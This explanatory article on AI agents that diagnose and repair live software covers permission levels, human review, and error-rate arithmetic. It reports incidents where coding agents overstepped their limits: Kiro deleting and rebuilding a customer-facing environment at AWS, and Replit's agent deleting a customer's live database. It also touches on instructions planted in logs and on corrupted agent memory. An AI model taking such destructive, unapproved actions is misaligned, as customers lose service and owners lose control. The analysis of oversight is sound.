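Several companies run repair agents on live systems, and most of these agents repair ordinary software. A person usually approves the repair before it reaches customers, but a few companies now let the agent release it without approval.

### Levels of permission

Software teams usually change code through a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can read and test before someone merges it into the shared code. The merged code reaches customers when the team releases it. A repair agent may therefore have permission to diagnose a fault, propose a change, merge it, or release it.

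An agent that can merge code can often release it too. In a walkthrough by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, a coding agent writes a fix and opens a pull request. A developer then approves and merges it, which triggers automatic deployment. If the agent could merge its own fixes, nothing in this setup would stop a bad one from going live.

Amazon's internal triage agent has the narrowest permissions. It finds out what set off an alarm, as Somarouthu describes in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (2026). Seer, which the error-tracking company Sentry describes in *Your agent can't fix what it can't see*, also writes the fix. So does the agent in *Stories from the Factory Floor*, by LaunchDarkly, which sells tools for controlling software releases. In *Replit Monitoring Agent*, Cortright (2026) announces an agent that can also release its fix. Microsoft's Azure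 SRE Agent resolves incidents alone in Autonomous mode and waits for approval in Review mode.

A smaller group of products repairs agents. Arize's *AI agent debugging tools* (2026) compares nine products that help developers debug agents, including LangSmith Engine, Comet's Opik and two that Arize itself sells.

| System | What it repairs | What it may do without approval | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
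| Kiro triage agent | Amazon's own servers | Diagnose | Chooses what to do next |
| AWS DevOps Agent with Kiro | Cloud applications | Diagnose and open a pull request | Merges the change |
| Sentry Seer | Customers' software | Diagnose and open a draft pull request | Reviews and merges the change |
| LaunchDarkly's three agents | The company's own platform | Diagnose, plan and open a pull request | Reviews the change |
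| Azure SRE Agent | Cloud services | Resolve incidents, in Autonomous mode | Approves actions, in Review mode |
| Replit Monitoring Agent | Customers' apps | Diagnose, fix and release, if the owner turns on automatic publishing | Reads a report afterwards |
| LangSmith Engine | Agents | Diagnose and suggest a fix | Reviews the issue and the pull request |
| Comet Opik | Agents | Diagnose and suggest a fix | Approves every edit |

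### Amazon's triage agent

Kiro is Amazon's coding agent, and Somarouthu's team runs the servers that carry its requests to models from several developers. When an alarm goes off, someone has to triage it, which means working out whether the problem is real, what broke and who is affected. A drop in availability could come from a lack of capacity, a fraud attack, a faulty release or a badly set alarm, and the evidence for each is in a different place. The team now gives this work to an agent built on Kiro itself:

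1. The alarm opens a ticket, and a dispatcher starts a separate agent session for it.
2. The agent sees an index of 107 playbooks, each with instructions for one kind of situation. It opens the full text only when a playbook matches the ticket, because loading them all would fill its context.
3. It searches logs and measurements through read-only access to the cloud accounts. It can pass routine searches to cheaper models. For ambiguous judgements it consults models from three developers, and gathers more evidence if they disagree.
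4. It posts a diagnosis on the ticket and links each claim to the query behind it.
5. The on-call engineer, who is responsible for emergencies at that hour, reads the diagnosis and decides what to do.

In Somarouthu's main example, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because a model's replies were stalling partway through. The agent posted its diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It had confirmed that customers were affected and ruled out several explanations, leaving either a bug in production or a change in capacity. The engineer still had to choose between escalating the incident and addressing the bug.

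Another alarm looked like a capacity problem affecting a whole model. The agent matched each error to the record of where that request had gone and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two of the isolated groups of servers. This led to the discovery of a hidden bug in another system. An engineer could have made the same comparison, but probably wouldn't have done so in the middle of a weekend night.

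Reads make up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls. A mistaken read wastes time but leaves the servers as they were. Only about one call in 32 can change anything, so the team could require approval for those calls without interrupting the agent often. Read-only access also limits the damage if someone plants instructions in the logs.

The agent also makes some lasting changes to itself. It stores engineers' corrections and receives them in every later session. It edits documentation that misled it, and after an unfamiliar incident it drafts a new playbook or an addition to an existing one. Engineers review the playbooks as they would review code.

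This learning process has failed at least once. When a session was interrupted, the software that captured lessons saved whatever text was waiting, including raw comments from tickets. Later sessions used those comments as lessons. The team now checks that each lesson has the required structure and removes bad entries every night. The structural check would stop a stray comment, but not a false lesson in the correct format, such as a 60-day return limit.

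Somarouthu reports about 250 investigations in a representative month, with a median time of 13.6 minutes, so the Sunday incident was typical in length. These are Amazon's own figures, and they don't measure how many diagnoses were right. The closest thing to an error count is a mention of hundreds of corrections against thousands of completed runs. We can't calculate an error rate from that, because engineers correct only the mistakes they notice.

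### Agents that write the fix

Sentry's software records errors from live programs, along with the requests that led to them. The company illustrates its repair tool, Seer, with an online checkout that fails because payments take more than 30 seconds. An agent that saw only the checkout code might lengthen the timeout or add a retry. The recorded requests show that the payment service is waiting for the inventory service, where checking stock takes 28 seconds instead of about 0.2. A database change three hours earlier had removed an index that the database needs to find items quickly. Seer proposes restoring the index, and a coding agent then opens a draft pull request with a test for the failure.

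Sentry reports that Seer finds a root cause in under two minutes and completes a full run in about six. Over six months, the share of its pull requests that developers merged rose from 41% to 46%. Merge rate is a rough measure of quality, because developers sometimes merge a fix that turns out to be wrong, or close a good one when a colleague has already solved the problem.

In May 2026 Sentry advised customers to have the agent open draft pull requests, and warned against building a system that repairs and deploys without a human involved. A month later, Sentry's *Signal* went further, describing software that is starting to fix itself in production and a process with no pull requests waiting in a queue. Sentry has a commercial interest in such a process because it sells the error data the process would need.

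The customers in that second article use agents more cautiously than its introduction suggests. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has one agent examine its crash data every day and judge whether a crash has a fixable cause. If the agent is confident enough, a second agent proposes a fix, and a person reviews every fix. Sentry says this helped cut out-of-memory crashes by up to 80% from their peak. But crash rates often fall from a peak anyway, and Cursor's engineers were presumably fixing crashes in other ways too.

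Factory, a company that makes coding agents, gives its own incident agent more freedom. After one release, a database query failed because an index was missing, and the agent resolved the error within minutes by creating the index. The error message specified the exact index, so the agent didn't have to search for the cause. This kind of fault is well suited to automated repair, but it is much easier to diagnose than an error caused by a dropped index two services away from where the error appears.

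LaunchDarkly divides the work among three agents. The first investigates alerts and failed releases. If it finds a real problem and is at least moderately confident, it writes a repair plan. The second checks the evidence and the plan against the original alert, then approves the plan, rewrites it or sends it to a person. The third makes the change and asks the on-call engineer to review it.

Having a second agent check the plan before anyone writes code saves work when the first agent has misread the alert. The check is less useful if both agents rely on the same wrong information, such as the shop's outdated policy page. The engineer's review would then be the first independent check.

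### Agents that release the fix

Replit announced its Monitoring Agent in October 2026, fifteen months after its coding agent deleted a customer's live database. The new agent can read an app's production logs and measurements. When an alert arrives, the agent investigates, makes and validates a fix, and emails the owner a summary. It publishes the fix itself only if the owner has turned on automatic publishing.

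The case for automatic fixes is stronger at Replit than it would be at a bank. Many of Replit's customers build apps alone, by describing what they want. They have no on-call engineer, so without an automatic fix, a broken app may stay broken until morning. Some also couldn't judge a code change if the agent asked them to approve it.

Cortright doesn't explain what validation involves, and gives no figures for how many fixes work or make things worse. Those figures matter because a fix can pass its tests and still be wrong, as many AI-written security patches were. An owner who turns on automatic publishing is relying on Replit's tests to catch more wrong fixes than the tests for those patches did, or on being able to undo the damage.

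Microsoft lets the owner set the level of autonomy for each response plan, which is a set of instructions for one type of incident. Its documentation recommends adjusting the instructions or increasing the plan's autonomy if the plan consistently has a low success rate. More autonomy could help if incidents remained unresolved because nobody approved the agent's actions in time, but if the agent was proposing the wrong actions, more autonomy would remove the human approval step that had been stopping them. The owner should find out which problem the plan has before changing its autonomy.

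None of these products would be likely to notice the coat refund. They start from crashes, errors and alarms, and the refund produced none.

### Products that repair agents

LangSmith Engine starts from trajectories, the recorded runs of an agent, which are at least the right evidence. According to Arize, Engine was still in beta in August 2026. By default, it scans the runs every six hours and groups similar failures into one issue with a priority, links to the runs, a diagnosis and a suggested fix. It also suggests an evaluator, which checks for the same failure in later runs. From the issue, a reviewer can open a pull request and add examples of the failure to a test set. If the evaluator finds the failure again after someone closes the issue, Engine can reopen it.

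That last step addresses a gap in the replay experiments, which showed only that a change would have prevented one recorded failure. An evaluator that keeps running can show whether the failure comes back in later work. But like any detector, it can miss the failure, in which case the issue stays closed and the repair looks successful.

Opik scans the previous day's runs each night. Its companion agent, Ollie, can edit code on the developer's computer, rerun the failed inputs, and test the new version on other cases. The developer approves every edit. Arize's product, Signal, groups recurring failures and recommends changes. In some configurations, another agent can then open a pull request.

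These products work too slowly to keep an individual customer's request from failing. At 10,000 requests a day, the shop's agent could handle 2,500 between one Engine scan and the next. Grouping failures could still help the shop trace a recurring fault, but Engine would first have to recognise the wrong refunds as failures, and the trajectories alone would not show that the refunds were wrong.

Arize based its comparison on the companies' documentation and a common list of debugging tasks. The comparison describes what the products are built to do, but doesn't measure how often each one finds the right cause. Arize advises readers to treat generated diagnoses as hypotheses and to test how often their own engineers accept them.

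Amazon applies similar analysis to Kiro, the basis of its triage agent. According to Kiro's *The hidden inefficiencies in AI coding (and how we find them)*, a language model examines thousands of sessions every day from users who have given permission. It looks for wasted work as well as failures, since an agent that finishes in 17 messy steps may have a fault that one finishing in 5 doesn't. Amazon uses the findings to help improve Kiro's instructions and tool definitions.

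### Evidence from outside the companies

Most of the published figures measure speed, volume or how often developers accepted a proposal. An owner deciding how much to let an agent do would also need to know how often its diagnosis was right, how many released fixes later had to be reversed, and how many faults would have gone away without it. Companies with good results also tend to be the ones that publish them, so the figures may overstate how well these systems usually work.

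Researchers can answer part of this with benchmarks of cloud failures, where they plant the fault and can check whether the service recovers. STRATUS, the research system that reverses its own failed remedies, did better than earlier agents on two of these benchmarks, which supports giving repair agents a reliable way to undo their changes. The result is weaker evidence about the products above, which run on newer models and face faults that arise in normal operation. A simulated service also has no customers who could lose money while the agent tries one remedy after another.

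### The AWS interruption of December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported a 13-hour interruption at AWS the previous December. Engineers had let Kiro, which had an engineer's full permissions, change a system that customers used. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro deleted the environment and rebuilt it.

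The newspaper also reported a second incident involving another Amazon coding tool. In both cases, the agents had the same permissions as their users, who didn't need a colleague's approval for the changes. A senior AWS employee told the paper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon disputes much of this. It confirms that AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that helps customers track their spending, was unavailable in one region, but attributes this to a misconfigured role, not to AI. An engineer had broader permissions than expected, and the company says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Its reply calls the interruption brief but gives no duration, and calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon added safeguards afterwards, including mandatory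 peer review for access to production.

Neither Amazon nor the newspaper disputes that the engineer had too much access. They disagree mainly about which defect to call the cause, and as in the refund case, there is more than one candidate. If Kiro chose to delete a live environment, the model made a poor decision. The permissions allowed that decision to take effect, and they are what Amazon could fix reliably.

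The Decoder observes that the new safeguards are in tension with the claim that this was simply user error. But mandatory review would also catch human mistakes, so adopting it doesn't show that Amazon privately blames the AI. The public evidence isn't enough to tell whether a human engineer with the same access would have made the same choice.

By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. That protects the owner only if the person approving the action understands it and has a reason to refuse. An engineer who has asked an agent to fix something may be inclined to accept its plan. LegalZoom, an online legal services company, has a stricter version of its approval process in which the proposer and approver must be different people. Its software also rereads the data just before applying an approved change, and rejects the change if the data has changed since the proposal. Without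 this check, a repair that was right when the agent wrote it could overwrite newer data, because approval may take several minutes.

### The limit set by human review

Requiring a person to approve every repair works only while people have time to read the repairs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year.

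The company roughly reached its target after ten months. By then, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written, and each reviewer was handling twice as many pull requests as before. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. More of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment.

This didn't produce an obvious rise in faulty code. The rates at which developers reversed changes or fixed them after merging stayed flat. That is some evidence that the company could safely reduce human review, but both measures count only problems that someone noticed. They might miss a change that made the code harder to maintain or caused a few wrong refunds. He and colleagues also chose an unusually favourable case, a company that gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools. And most of the changes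 were ordinary development work, whereas a repair agent changes a system that is already failing.

Automated review doesn't necessarily make it easier for developers to keep up with code review. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590. Developers who used AI to review code did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. The most overloaded developers may have been the most likely to adopt it, which would hide some benefit. Still, the result gives a company no reason to expect an AI reviewer to clear its review backlog.

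In the survey, 71% also said that AI had moved their reviews towards larger questions such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. That suits the review of repairs, where the important question is often whether the agent fixed the right thing. Developers preferred to reduce their reviewing work before a pull request reached them, for example by having its author work through an automated review first. A company could require a repair agent to do the same.

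Rejected proposals also take time to review. At Seer's merge rate of 46%, developers see on average 2.2 proposals for each one they merge. If each review took 15 minutes, a merged fix would require about 33 minutes of review. A team that received 30 proposals a day would spend 7.5 hours reviewing them, roughly one person's full workday.

People under that pressure don't always check. TechTarget reports that SonarSource surveyed 1,100 developers and found that 96% didn't trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. SonarSource sells a tool that scans code for faults, so it benefits from the finding.

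### Removing review for small, reversible changes

Some companies have stopped human review entirely. Newman and colleagues quote instructions that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." By contrast, guidelines from the security organisation OWASP and the Debian software project require a person to review every pull request. Most repairs probably need a level of review between these two.

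A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on. Let e be the share of proposed repairs that are bad, k the share of bad repairs that a reviewer catches, h the average harm that a bad repair does after release, and c the cost of a review, including the harm done while the repair waits. Review is worthwhile when

e·k·h > c.

Suppose a review costs $25, 10% of repairs are bad, and a reviewer catches half of the bad ones. Review saves money if a bad repair does more than $500 of harm. If hurried reviewers catch only 10% of the bad repairs, the threshold rises to $2,500.

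The figures suggest a reason for removing some reviews that has little to do with trust in the agent. When people have to approve everything, they read each change less carefully, so k falls for the dangerous changes too. Dropping the least important reviews could make the others more thorough. Delaying a repair also does more harm than delaying a new feature, since customers keep encountering the fault until someone approves the fix.

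On the other hand, a small change can do a lot of damage. In Sentry's checkout example, a routine database change removed indexes labelled as unused. The change was easy to reverse, but in three hours it caused more than 1,800 errors for 340 users. The number of altered lines is therefore a poor guide to h. It is better to judge a change by which systems it can affect and how soon an alarm would reveal a fault.

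A change is also less reversible than it looks if nobody notices the harm. The shop could restore the old instruction in seconds, but it couldn't as easily recover the money it refunded because of the new one. Gradual drift is also harder to notice when many small changes are no longer reviewed.

Code review catches mistakes, and it also teaches people how a system works. In Newman and colleagues' survey, half of the developers said code review had become less valuable for learning new approaches, while 28% disagreed. A company that stopped reviewing repairs could find, during a serious incident, that few of its engineers understood the system.

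The agent shouldn't decide which of its own repairs are small enough to skip review. If it misunderstands the fault, it may misjudge the risk of the repair for the same reason. Ordinary software can instead apply a fixed list of repairs that are allowed without review. The shop might let its repair agent restart a stalled service or return the search tool to its previous version, provided automatic checks ran afterwards and could reverse the action. Changes to the refund policy, the payment limits or the nightly check would always need a person's review.

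The shop could then estimate e by having someone examine a random sample of the unreviewed repairs after release, which wouldn't delay any of them. The sample would need to be fairly large, because even if all 60 repairs in a sample were sound, the true share of bad ones could still be as high as about 5%.
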